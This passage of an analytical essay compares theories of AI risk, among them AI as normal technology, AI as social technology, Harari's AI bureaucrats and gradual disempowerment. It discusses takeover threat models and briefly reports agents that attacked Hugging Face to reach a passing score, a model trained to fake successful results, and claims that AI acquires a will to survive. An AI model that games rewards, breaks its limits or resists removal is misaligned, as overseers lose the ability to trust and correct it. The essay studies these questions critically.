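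Concentrated power makes both problems worse. If one company's agent controlled nearly every consumer device, a single mistake could destroy data everywhere, and the company's later bankruptcy would not repair the damage. When many programs depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, just as flaws in Microsoft Windows exposed many machines to computer worms in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. They also doubt that it would last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

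The legal scholar Paul Ohm reviewed their work sympathetically for Jotwell in June 2026. He thinks the word "normal" rightly places the burden of proof on those who expect AI to be unlike every earlier technology. But he finds that their work relies too much on resilience and gives too little attention to the companies and investors who profit from AI. Funding research and promoting competition seem to him like mild remedies if the underlying problem is that a few firms are already too powerful.

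### Resilience

Resilience is a system's capacity to deal with harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build it before harm occurs, so that shocks do less damage. Their proposals include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report incidents, and helping defenders use AI. These measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be far more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

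Narayanan and Kapoor use computer security as their model. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. Software became safer as a result, though only after a period when fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect another difficult transition with AI, and they worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices that can't afford good security.

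Some of their proposals would help only if their view of AI is right. They favour open models and wide access, because these spread power and strengthen defenders. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and that defending against such a system would require the central control they want to avoid. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. This is reasonable for measures governments can reverse, but nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

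Resilience also requires many institutions to do routine work at the same time. Incident reporting is one of the simpler measures, but the law on it still has gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that serious events could go unreported even under Europe's rules. It discusses the attack on Hugging Face, an incident at RubyGems in May 2026, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

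Narayanan and Kapoor admit that American governments have done little of this work. It would require Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and warnings to reach thousands of local organisations, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with a single order. They expect governments that keep postponing the slower work to end up imposing restrictions that are more burdensome and protect people less.

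## Is AI a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, but Farrell and colleagues think large models have more in common with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, because all of them let people use information that others have accumulated. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application, for example, is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgement of the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

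Libraries and LLMs both pass on what others have written, but LLMs also reorganise it, as markets and states do with other kinds of information. The price of coffee condenses what thousands of growers, shippers and drinkers know into one number, which a café owner can act on without knowing anything about the harvest. An LLM condenses an enormous body of text into a form that people can put to new uses, such as turning ornate prose into plain language.

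Farrell and colleagues treat the effects of large models as a separate question from whether the models are a cultural technology. Steam engines affected culture without being a cultural technology, and Wikipedia is a cultural technology whose effects may be limited. But calling AI a social technology doesn't imply that it is harmless, since print helped bring about the French Revolution.

### Why large models might not be agents

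Farrell and colleagues describe intelligent agents, such as people and other animals, as perceiving a changing world and acting on it, building models of it, revising those models as evidence comes in, and thinking up new goals. They argue that a large model instead summarises what people have written, and that it makes things up because it has no conception of truth and falsity. They allow that some other AI systems, in robotics for example, do try to find things out for themselves, but in 2025 they considered these systems far less capable than humans.

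The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, goes further than the paper he co-wrote. He denies that LLMs have goals even in the way a thermostat does. If a user tells an LLM to be an agent, it produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, which he says is different from being one. He thinks worrying that such models will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues.

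Unlike a card catalogue, a language model can send an email once developers add scaffolding. When the model predicts the text that would follow a description of an agent, that text may include an instruction to pay a baker £30,000, and the payment system will carry it out. An agent doesn't need to think up its own goals, so a system can fail the test that Farrell and colleagues set and still be an agent in the sense that it takes actions such as making payments.

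### Limited minds and the summaries they need

Farrell and Shalizi develop the social side of the thesis in *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that also argues against replacing officials with AI. They start from Herbert Simon, a political scientist, economist and AI pioneer. Simon held that people can't take in enough of the world to find the best solution to most of their problems, so they settle for one that is good enough. Institutions help by dividing up the work and directing each person's attention. A buyer can mostly watch prices, and a clerk can mostly watch the forms on her desk.

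Shalizi recounts that in January 1956, Simon and Allen Newell had designed a program to prove theorems in logic but were still waiting for the computer to run it on, so they had people run it instead. They wrote the parts of the program on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person followed the instructions on their card when called on, and together they proved the theorems.

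Systems like this, whether made of people or machines, work with coarse-grainings, which are summaries that leave out detail. Even macaques use them, signaling submission to others that would probably beat them in a fight. These signals give the troop a rough ranking, so no animal has to remember the details of every encounter. Human societies have millions of members and need summaries that work among strangers.

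Farrell and Shalizi want researchers to examine what information each coarse-graining discards and who gains or loses power as a result. Their example is the history of Chicago's grain trade, where people fought for years over how to summarise the quality of wheat.

### How Chicago graded its wheat

The historian William Cronon explains in *Nature's Metropolis* (1991) that wheat travelled in sacks in the 1840s. Buyers examined a sample and offered a price for that particular wheat. The farmer or merchant who shipped it owned it until the final sale, and could in principle have found the same sacks in a Manhattan warehouse several weeks later.

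The railways brought more grain than Chicago could handle in sacks. Dealers built steam-powered elevators, tall warehouses in which buckets on a belt lifted loose grain into bins. Moving a bushel from a railway car to a ship then cost half a cent, less than a tenth of the cost in St Louis, where men still carried sacks on their backs. But half-empty bins wasted money, so the elevator operators wanted to mix different farmers' wheat.

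In 1856, the Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, began sorting wheat into three categories. A farmer who delivered wheat to an elevator got a receipt for the same quantity and category, which he could sell much as he could spend a banknote. Traders no longer had to see the wheat they bought. According to Hansen's *Middlemen in the Market for Grain*, middlemen had previously depended on strong personal reputations with their clients, and grading allowed them to work on a larger scale.

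The categories left out a great deal, including whether the wheat was clean. Farmers got much the same price either way, so many didn't bother to clean their wheat, and some added chaff to make it heavier. Eastern buyers came to distrust Chicago wheat. The Board responded with finer grades, and by 1860 it had ten for wheat alone. Spring wheat that weighed more than 59 pounds a bushel was No. 1, wheat between 56 and 59 pounds was No. 2, and anything lighter was Rejected. Falling an ounce short of 56 pounds could lower the price by ten cents a bushel, or $50 for a family with 500 bushels to sell.

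Elevator operators could profit from what the grades still left out. In Cronon's example, one farmer sells 1,000 bushels of No. 2 wheat that weighs 59 pounds a bushel, and another sells 1,000 bushels of Rejected wheat that weighs 55. The operator mixes them, and the average weight is

(59 + 55) / 2 = 57 pounds a bushel

All 2,000 bushels are now No. 2. If the grades differ in price by ten cents, the operator has gained 1,000 × $0.10 = $100. Both farmers received the right price for their grade. The gain came from the first farmer's wheat, which was three pounds a bushel heavier than its grade required, and he received nothing for the extra weight.

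Farrell and Shalizi emphasise that the farmers struggled to explain what was wrong with a system that seemed so technical. Cronon adds that the farmers had powerful allies. Traders at the Board also feared the elevator operators, who alone knew how much grain was in store and sometimes issued receipts for grain that didn't exist. The Board and the city's newspapers led the attack on the operators. Illinois passed an ineffective law in 1867 and, after more agitation, another law in 1871. The farmers might have waited much longer if the grading system had harmed only them.

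### The same steps with case files

Suppose a city's housing office receives 10,000 requests for emergency help a year, each with a file of letters, bills and medical notes. An officer needs 40 minutes to read a file. The office then starts using an LLM that summarizes each file in half a page and marks it urgent, standard or low priority. Officers now need three minutes per file, so the reading takes 500 hours a year instead of about 6,700. Any officer can pick up any case, just as any trader could buy No. 2 wheat.

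Farrell and Shalizi would expect this summary to be least reliable on unusual files. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better results in common ones. Say the LLM grades 97% of the 9,800 ordinary files correctly but only half of the 200 unusual ones. One of the unusual files belongs to a man whose unpaid electricity bill is dangerous because he depends on an oxygen machine, but the LLM's summary reads "utility arrears, standard". The LLM makes 294 mistakes on ordinary files and 100 on unusual ones, so the office sees an excellent average of about 96% despite the high error rate on unusual files.

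Tired officers miss things too. But Farrell and Shalizi cite a 2019 paper in which Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein argue that an official who meets a strange case uses it to refine her understanding of the policy, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with misplaced confidence. Farrell and Shalizi think the same is true of LLMs. This is plausible for a model that only assigns labels, but less certain for an LLM that the office also instructs to report anything odd. The office could measure how often that instruction works.

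Someone could also profit from differences within a grade. Suppose the city pays a contractor £500 for each standard case it resolves. Half cost £200 to resolve and half cost £800, so the contractor breaks even if it takes them as they come. If it can read the full files and choose only the easy cases, it makes £300 on each and leaves the hard ones to the city's own staff. This could happen even if the LLM graded every case correctly, as the inspectors in Cronon's example had graded the wheat.

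Anyone with scales could check whether a bushel of wheat weighed 56 pounds, but nobody can say exactly what an LLM ignores when it summarises a file. Farrell and Shalizi think this will make it hard to compensate for the lost information, and hard for people harmed by the loss to explain their grievance. But the housing office still has the original files, whereas a grain elevator operator couldn't separate wheat once it was mixed. An officer could read 200 files in full each year and compare them with the summaries, which would take about 130 hours. A random 200 would include only about four unusual files, so she would have to seek those out.

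### Models that learn from results

The thesis fits text prediction best, because a model that reproduces the patterns of human writing can reasonably be called a summary of culture. But reinforcement learning can favour outputs that people would rarely write. Shalizi says in a footnote that training on human feedback aims to some extent at a different distribution from the original text's. He is interested in how developers might "tilt" the distribution to get particular effects.

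An example with invented numbers shows how much difference tilting can make. A model that has only learned to predict text faces an impossible programming task. It admits failure 90% of the time, asks for help 9% of the time and fakes a successful result 1% of the time. Developers then reward it only for results that look successful. Suppose that this multiplies the weight of faking by 1,000 and leaves the other two weights alone. The probability that the model fakes a result is now

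(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.90 + 0.09) ≈ 0.91

The AI still learned from human writing how to fake results. But someone who thought of it as a summary of that writing would expect it to admit to faking them nine times out of ten.

This kind of training fits the thesis if people supply the scores, because the raters' opinions are another kind of human information in the system, as Farrell and colleagues argue. It fits less easily if the score comes from an automatic check on whether a program runs. It is also hard to describe what AlphaGo learned from playing against itself as a summary of human play.

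Farrell and Shalizi also argue that LLMs aren't optimisers, even though optimisers adjust their parameters during training. They cite the "hot mess" study as evidence that models become more erratic the longer they reason. The distinction between being an optimiser and being trained by one is sound, and Kenton and colleagues made a similar distinction. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a passing score for days, which the comparison with a card catalogue gives no reason to expect.

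James Evans, who wrote the original thesis with three others, now combines it with something closer to the agent view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) still prefer to model AI systems as a cultural and social technology rather than as humanlike minds. But they also call a model that reads a culture "a new actor rewriting it", and acknowledge a mild tension between the two descriptions. A model could be an actor in this sense without having goals, just by changing what people write.

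### Organisations as agents

Even if large models are social technologies, they could still be agents, because some social technologies may be agents themselves. The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes this argument about organisations such as firms, courts, churches and states:

1. Social scientists can't make sense of what certain organisations do without treating them as agents. Economists assume that a firm tries to maximise its profit, for example, and scholars of the Cold War often model the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game.
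2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it really has the property. This is why we believe in electromagnetic fields.
3. We therefore have provisional grounds for thinking that these organisations really are agents.

According to List, an agent has some states that represent how things are and others that represent how it would like them to be, and it can act on both. He treats successful prediction from Dennett's intentional stance as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett thought that being predictable in this way is all it takes to be an agent.

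One objection is that an organisation's beliefs and aims are only those of its members. In reply, List argues that a group can hold a view that none of its members hold. For example, a bank's committee might lend only if a business is solvent, the loan is secured and demand is steady.

| | Solvent? | Secured? | Steady demand? | Lend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
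| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the committee members vote on each condition separately and then apply the rule, the committee lends, although each member alone would have refused. List suggests that such organisations are AI systems that run on people instead of electronics, much as Simon and Newell's program ran on Simon's family.

Some groups, such as pedestrians on a street or workers on strike, aren't agents, because their members' individual choices explain what happens. A market probably fails List's test for agency too, since nothing in it represents goals for the market as a whole, but a state, including its bureaucracy, passes. So comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies doesn't settle whether an AI system can be an agent.

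Farrell comes close to a reply in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter. He quotes Shalizi, who wrote in 2010 that markets and bureaucracies have an implacable drive to expand, but that words like "agenda" and "purpose" are too anthropomorphic to describe it. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, also questions whether group agents exist. She contrasts List and Philip Pettit's theory with an account of how individuals synchronise their intentions, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work.

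A system with no purpose of its own can be as hard to stop as one that has a purpose. When a government bans a drug, smugglers find new routes, though none of them is trying to preserve the market. Whether an organisation is an agent matters more for deciding whom to blame than for judging how hard it is to stop. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet nobody bore a legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm. List thinks the company itself should have borne it, and that autonomous AI systems could leave similar gaps in responsibility. He would allow them in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or someone has arranged to take on the liability. The second condition is more practical, since a court can check a contract far more easily than whether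 a machine reasons morally.

### Blind spots, sameness and power

The social-technology view helps people notice large-scale harms that could happen even if no AI system had a bad goal. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi mention the famine when discussing governments that might come to rely on LLMs that avoid inconvenient facts. The false figures in China came from people, but an LLM that learned from such figures would repeat them. If every ministry used the same LLM, their summaries would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

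AI could also make culture more uniform. Large models tend to be most accurate about whatever is most common in their training data. Farrell and colleagues connect this with Max Weber's worry that markets and bureaucracies would be deadening and homogenising. They also cite John Stuart Mill, who thought trade would expose people to other ways of life. They leave open which will happen with AI, and suggest that models with different perspectives could debate one another. Guilbeault and colleagues add that a culture becomes harder to predict once people use models to produce it. A model might forecast next year's restaurant reviews quite well from this year's, but not if half the reviewers start writing with its help.

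The third harm is concentrated power. Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers profit from cheap writing and writers profit from cheap distribution. Large models make this old conflict worse because they process all the available writing at once and a few companies own them. Farrell and colleagues expect power to move towards those who can make full use of the models, and away from people who supply the data and people the models are used on, such as the man with the oxygen machine.

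Farrell and colleagues argue from history and don't measure how far any of the harms has gone. They also point out that people eventually limited the damage from earlier social technologies, with libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banks, but only after long, deliberate effort.

They think talk of superintelligence gets in the way of this effort. In their view, it reduces policy to a choice between fear of a machine takeover and hope for a perfect assistant, so few people ask who gains and who loses from systems already in use. Farrell and Shalizi trace the idea of superintelligence to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's, and say that many people who built and funded modern AI based their strategies on it. They complain that discussions of research into what AI is doing now keep turning into disputes about when superintelligence will arrive.

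An idea that comes from fiction can still be right, as when H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Farrell and his co-authors also give no evidence that people who worry about superintelligence pay less attention to other harms, and that worry may have got some of them interested in AI policy. But a city that checked its housing system only for signs of scheming would never find out about the oxygen machine. A laboratory that thought of its agents as card catalogues could just as easily make the opposite mistake, because it would see little reason to isolate them.

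## Could AI take over human institutions from inside?

Farrell and Shalizi compare AI to a bureaucracy to ask what its summaries leave out. Harari makes a similar comparison but thinks AI systems could end up in charge. He set out this argument in his 2024 book *Nexus* and has repeated it in talks and interviews throughout 2026. He says that human power comes from information networks and that AI is the first technology that can make decisions inside them. An AI system could therefore gain power over people without an army, by working in their banks, courts and ministries.

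### Power through paperwork

In Harari's account, people dominate the planet because they can cooperate in very large numbers. One of his examples is the atomic bomb, which even the most brilliant physicist can't build alone. She needs miners to dig the uranium, engineers to build the centrifuges and farmers to feed everybody. Something also has to persuade all these people to work together, so physicists, Harari observes, usually take their orders from experts in ideology or religion.

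Records matter as much as beliefs. Harari's Greek newspaper article *Φοβού τους γραφειοκράτες της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("Beware the bureaucrats of artificial intelligence") describes how writing changed land ownership. Before writing, a field was yours if your neighbours agreed it was, and they might let you farm it but not sell it to a stranger. Kings could not remember who owned which field in hundreds of distant villages, so they struggled to raise taxes and pay for armies. Then scribes in Mesopotamia began to record ownership on clay tablets, and someone with the right tablet could win a field in court even if the neighbours had picked its fruit for years.

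People decided how to use clay tablets and printing presses, but Harari says AI can decide for itself which books to print or whom to bomb. In GZERO Media's *AI is a “social weapon of mass destruction” to humanity*, he calls it "the first technology in history that can take power away from us".

Thermostats and stock-market circuit breakers also act without human approval, so Harari's claim depends on what counts as a decision. In *How to safeguard your mind in the age of junk information*, he says that a machine is AI only if it can learn, change by itself and come up with ideas that people can't anticipate. This rules out the thermostat, but it also makes AI unpredictable by definition. In the 2024 interview about *Nexus*, he argues that safety mechanisms and regulations can't be enough because AI is unpredictable in this way.

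A definition can't determine what real systems will do. We can predict that a good chess program will move only its own pieces, even though we can't predict every move. Similarly, the bank's payment limit will constrain even an inventive loan agent, unless the agent finds a way around it.

### A lawyer in the savannah

Harari thinks films like *The Terminator* have made people complacent, because they see no robot rebellion and conclude that all is well. He compares AI to the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States, who may be unable to bake a cookie or make a shoe. She would be weaker than any lion in the savannah, but inside the American legal system she is more powerful than all the lions in the world because she knows how to use its rules. An AI system in a bank is in the same position, since people have already built the institution and given it a job there, so it doesn't have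 to mine metal and build robots.

He calls such systems "AI bureaucrats" and considers Kafka's novel *The Trial* a better guide to the danger than *The Terminator*. In the novel, a court prosecutes a man who never comes to understand it. In 2024 he still described AI systems as idiots outside their narrow fields. That description is now out of date, since one language model can do many kinds of office work, but his argument does not depend on the systems being narrow.

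In 2026 he has put more emphasis on how well AI suits this work. He gave that year's Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Linacre College, Oxford. The description in Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization* calls AIs "native bureaucrats" that can remember laws, transactions and scriptures far better than any human. It lists bank loans, university admissions, prison sentences and military strikes among the decisions they might take over. Business Today's *Sapiens author warns* reports an October interview in which he said people were "born in the forest, not in the office", whereas AI is at home in the office.

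AI also never needs to rest. The Soviet Union didn't have enough KGB agents to follow every citizen all day, or enough analysts to interpret what they would have found. Harari expects networks built on AI to have neither problem.

One objection is that a chess program depends on an artificial world of boards and rules, and would be helpless in a jungle. According to Video Highlight's summary of the lecture, Harari replied that human intelligence depends on its surroundings too. Ancient microbes filled the atmosphere with the oxygen that later animals needed, and people have filled the world with data, which suits AI.

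This is a good answer to people who think AI must be able to survive alone before it can be dangerous. But the lawyer analogy is also reassuring in a way Harari doesn't discuss, because the lawyer's power depends on other people. Her client can dismiss her, a judge can rule against her, and her profession can take away her licence. An AI system with a post in a bank would depend on the bank in much the same way.

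The reassurance weakens as AI systems fill the other posts. If a judge uses a model to summarise the case and both lawyers use the same model to write their arguments, everyone in the courtroom may miss a mistake that appears in all three documents. Harari imagines billions of AI bureaucrats across health care, education and the military, so his argument is mainly about what happens when few of the people who could overrule an AI system still do so.

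He also overstates the importance of memory. A bank's database stores every transaction, but it doesn't run the bank. An AI system gains power only when people let it decide what to do with the records.

### The social media precedent

Harari's main evidence is that AI has already caused one catastrophe. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube set their algorithms to increase engagement, meaning the time people spent on the site. The algorithms learned to spread more hatred, fear and greed because these hold people's attention, though no executive had asked for this. Harari says the result destabilised democracies all over the world, and that these algorithms were extremely primitive compared with what is coming.

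He cites no study for this in the interview, and researchers still disagree, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, about how much harm the algorithms have done. Harari's claim has four parts, and each needs different evidence:

1. Companies trained their algorithms to maximise engagement. Company documents and engineers can confirm this.
2. The algorithms therefore showed people more hateful material. Researchers can compare an algorithm's feed with the same users' posts in order of time.
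3. Seeing this material made people more hostile. Researchers can test this by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users.
4. The extra hostility destabilised whole societies. This requires comparisons between countries or periods, which differ in many other ways.

The second part could be true and the third false, if angry posts mainly attract people who were already angry. A randomised experiment can test this, but it may miss much of the effect on a society. Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithms have raised hostility in a country by ten points, two from what people see in their own feeds and eight from newspapers and politicians who have learned to write in the style the algorithms promote. An experiment that changed the feeds of a few thousand people would find an effect of about two points, because those people would still have the same newspapers and politicians as everyone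 else.

Comparisons between countries have the opposite weakness, because they also reflect every other cause of hostility. In the same interview, Harari himself says that political leaders often split their nations into hostile tribes on purpose, and he accuses Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, of building a career this way. To judge how much the algorithms are to blame, we would need to know how well such leaders would have done without them.

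The size of the effect is unsettled, but if Harari is right about all four parts, algorithms took over newspaper editors' job of choosing what millions of people read and did serious damage to public life without robots. That would support his claim that a post in an institution is enough.

It would give much less support to the idea that AI wants something for itself. The companies set the algorithms' goal, and could have scored them on something else but made money from engagement. As with the bank's first-year score, a system found a harmful way to reach a target that its owners had chosen. The owners could also have turned the system off, although doing so would have cost them a great deal of money.

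An AI official built on a large language model might also behave differently from a feed. Farrell and Shalizi point out that the models behind advertising and social media are cheap to update, so they can respond quickly when people's behavior changes. Developers rarely retrain the largest language models, though they can change a model's instructions overnight. A ministry that used one might have more time to notice a harmful pattern in its behavior before it got worse, but might also have to wait longer for a fix.

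### Decisions that nobody can score

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could do what officials do, because officials constantly have to choose between goals that have no common measure. They are responding to people who, they think, misunderstand this work and imagine a government in which AI agents carry out the leader's orders exactly, with no clerks to distort them.

Two examples come from Herbert Simon and his co-authors. In the first half of the twentieth century, the American government's Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. The War Production Board had to balance the needs of the war against those of civilians. Each agency's goals conflicted, and no calculation could determine how much of one was worth giving up for the other.

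Suppose that an agency can afford only one of two projects. A road would employ 1,000 people now and nobody later. A dam would employ 400 people now and lead to 900 jobs in two years. If w is the value of a job in two years compared with a job today, then

value of the road = 1,000

value of the dam = 400 + 900w

The dam is better if w is greater than 600/900, or two thirds. A computer can work that out, but it can't find the right value of w by looking at more data. People who need work this winter will give a different answer from people who expect to need it later, and the agency has to choose between their answers.

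Officials at every level usually settle such conflicts by bargaining and by adjusting their goals as they go. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that orders from the top might account for only a small part of a government's coordination. Much of the rest happens when people in different offices adjust to one another. An agency could ask a language model to choose between the road and the dam, but Farrell and Shalizi see no general way to measure whether it chose well or to train it to choose better.

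Their other objection is that people will manipulate the machine. Senior officials in China have judged provincial administrators by statistics such as economic growth, and the administrators have found ways to improve the statistics without improving anything else. Farrell and Shalizi expect the same if the central government starts to rely on reports written by language models. An administrator whose career depends on the report can have his staff write the documents that the model will read. Suppose he can spend a month repairing schools, which raises his score by two points, or rewriting the files about them, which raises it by five. If every administrator rewrites the files, the average score rises by five points although nobody has repaired a school.

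Harari describes a dictatorship as a network that sends all its information to one centre, and a democracy as one that makes decisions in many places and can correct mistakes at the centre through elections, courts and a free press. The Soviet Union failed partly because the people at its centre couldn't process so much information. An AI system might be able to, so some people expect AI to help dictatorships. Farrell and Shalizi reply that repression hides what a dictator most needs to know. If the police stop every protest before it begins, the state has few examples for training a model to predict the next one.

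Farrell and Shalizi name Harari among the people who make this prediction about dictatorships, citing his work from 2018. By 2024 he was more cautious, calling the prediction a hypothesis and saying that a centralised AI would sooner or later make a terrible mistake that nobody could correct. He also advised dictators to fear AI, because an AI adviser could be their most powerful subordinate. Powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, he says, while none fell to a democratic revolution.

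### Bad officials can still hold office

Farrell and Shalizi give good reasons to expect AI to do these jobs badly, but they don't show that it can't hold them. A human official has no formula for comparing the road with the dam either, and she still chooses between them. If a ministry asks a language model to choose and then builds whatever it recommends, the model has made the decision, even if its reasons are poor.

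Manipulating the AI doesn't prevent a takeover either. Administrators rewrite their files only if the model's report affects their careers, and employees manipulate human managers all the time while the managers remain in charge. But manipulation does make it less likely that whoever controls the AI will get exactly what they want. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively bet that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than supporters hope and critics fear.

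The lack of a good measure could even make it easier for AI to take over these posts. A trading firm will soon notice if its AI system loses money. A ministry may never find out that its system makes poor trade-offs between jobs now and jobs later, but it will notice how much it saves on salaries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable on minor ones, but this safeguard works poorly if nobody can agree on what counts as a mistake.

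Politics could stop a ministry from handing decisions to AI, because people who lose from a decision want somebody to answer for it. If a minister chooses a dam over a road, those who wanted the road can campaign against her and vote her government out. If she tells them that a model made the choice, they may well demand that she get rid of the model. This objection is stronger against the prediction that people will hand over government because AI is so obviously better at it than against a handover that happens office by office to save money.

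### Three things a takeover could mean

Harari often says that AI will "take over", and the phrase covers several situations with very different remedies.

| Meaning | What it would look like at the bank |
|---|---|
| AI makes most of the decisions | The agent approves or refuses nearly every loan, under rules that the directors can change |
| AI pursues ends of its own | The agent uses its loans to achieve something that the directors never wanted, and looks for another way when they forbid it |
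| AI is impossible to remove | The directors want to get rid of the agent and can't |

His argument most strongly supports the first. He expects the pressure to trust AI with finance to grow as AI systems come to understand the economy in more detail than any person could. Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, which carries an interview from The Economist, reports that he thinks AI will almost inevitably get control of the financial system. He points out that many people already trust bitcoin's algorithm more than they trust bankers.

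It can be hard to tell from outside whether this has happened. In 2024, Harari described two accounts of how Israel's military used AI to choose targets in Gaza. In one, people bombed whatever the system identified, with very little checking. In the other, the system flagged a building and analysts then reviewed all the evidence. He wasn't sure which account to believe and thought practice had probably varied. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the bank's loan officer, whose signature looks the same whether or not she has read the file.

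Counting decisions is also a poor way to measure power. Suppose a bank's software checks a million card payments a day and blocks the riskiest 2%. It makes practically all of the bank's decisions about payments. But if the directors tell it to block only 1%, their one decision changes the outcome of 10,000 payments a day. AI would have taken over in a more serious sense only if it also made decisions like that, or if the directors approved whatever limit it proposed.

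Harari's support for the second meaning is much weaker. At Davos in January 2026, he told the story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it for themselves. Harari calls the story part myth and part history. He thinks leaders who want AI to fight their wars are making the same mistake.

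But the mercenaries had wanted land and wealth before Vortigern hired them. The story is supposed to help us judge whether AI systems have ambitions of their own, so it can't be evidence that they do. Harari also said that AI agents had shown in the past four years that they can acquire a will to survive, but he gave no example. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that AI systems will do forbidden things to reach a goal, but it doesn't show that they want to survive for its own sake.

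In London in October, Harari made the more general argument that there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one (The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026). The physicists in his own example seem to be a counterexample, at least among people. They may well be cleverer than the politicians, who can give them orders because politicians control the network. Harari could answer that AI will be good at ideology as well as physics, since he expects it to take over everything made of words. But AI could be extremely persuasive without having any aim beyond the one in its instructions.

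Harari doesn't explain why AI officials would become AI rulers with their own plans. For that he needs something like Bostrom and Carlsmith's argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain power. His useful addition to that argument is a world in which people have already given AI systems positions of influence for ordinary commercial reasons. A misaligned system there would have much less to do than Carlsmith's power-seeking systems, which have to hack, earn or persuade their way into those positions.

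The third meaning falls between the other two. Harari responds to the claim that people could always pull the plug by asking how anyone would pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution. One faulty system is easy to shut down, but nobody can shut down every hospital, school and army at once. This argument is persuasive, but it would apply equally if AI were only a tool, since coal and oil make no decisions and still became hard to give up.

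People may be able to correct a technology even if they can't remove it. Nobody can abolish electricity, but governments can make it safer and change how companies generate it. Harari thinks AI will be different because people will stop understanding the institutions it runs. He suggests that in ten years we may understand finance about as well as cows and chickens do now. The financial system controls their lives, and they have no idea that it exists. He calls this loss of understanding "collective dementia" and fears it more than killer robots.

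The comparison with cows is partly unfair, because people write the financial regulations. Most people don't understand the bond market today, but they can still vote for a government that regulates it. They rely on auditors, regulators and journalists who do understand it. If those experts came to depend on AI to understand the market, voters could still demand a correction, but nobody would know what to change. Harari doesn't show that this will happen, and it would take a long time to happen by accident if regulators kept enough staff who could do the work without AI.

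The law could make removal harder much sooner. Harari ended his Davos talk by asking whether countries will recognise AI systems as legal persons, which can own property and bring lawsuits. Many countries already treat corporations this way, New Zealand has recognised rivers, and India has recognised certain gods. Human executives or trustees make the decisions in each case. An AI system could make them itself, so it could run a company with no people in it. A bank can switch off a loan agent it owns, but it would have no right to switch off an agent that owned its own company and could sue.

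Legislators can prevent this by refusing to grant such rights, and Harari wants them to decide soon. But he worries that they may not be free to choose. If the United States recognised millions of AI systems as legal persons and they started companies, other countries would have to let those companies in or cut themselves off from part of the American financial system. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, a Romanian article on the Economist interview, reports that he predicted AIs will take control within ten years but immediately added that this is not inevitable.

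## Could people lose control of their institutions without any AI seeking it?

Harari's AI bureaucrats gain power when people give them posts in banks, courts and ministries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of those institutions even if every AI system did its job as instructed and none wanted power. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and that AI could remove that need.

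Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
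5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens, and may even struggle to stay alive.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that people are protected because institutions depend on them. This dependence is easier to overlook than elections because no society has ever done without it.

### Workers, audiences and soldiers

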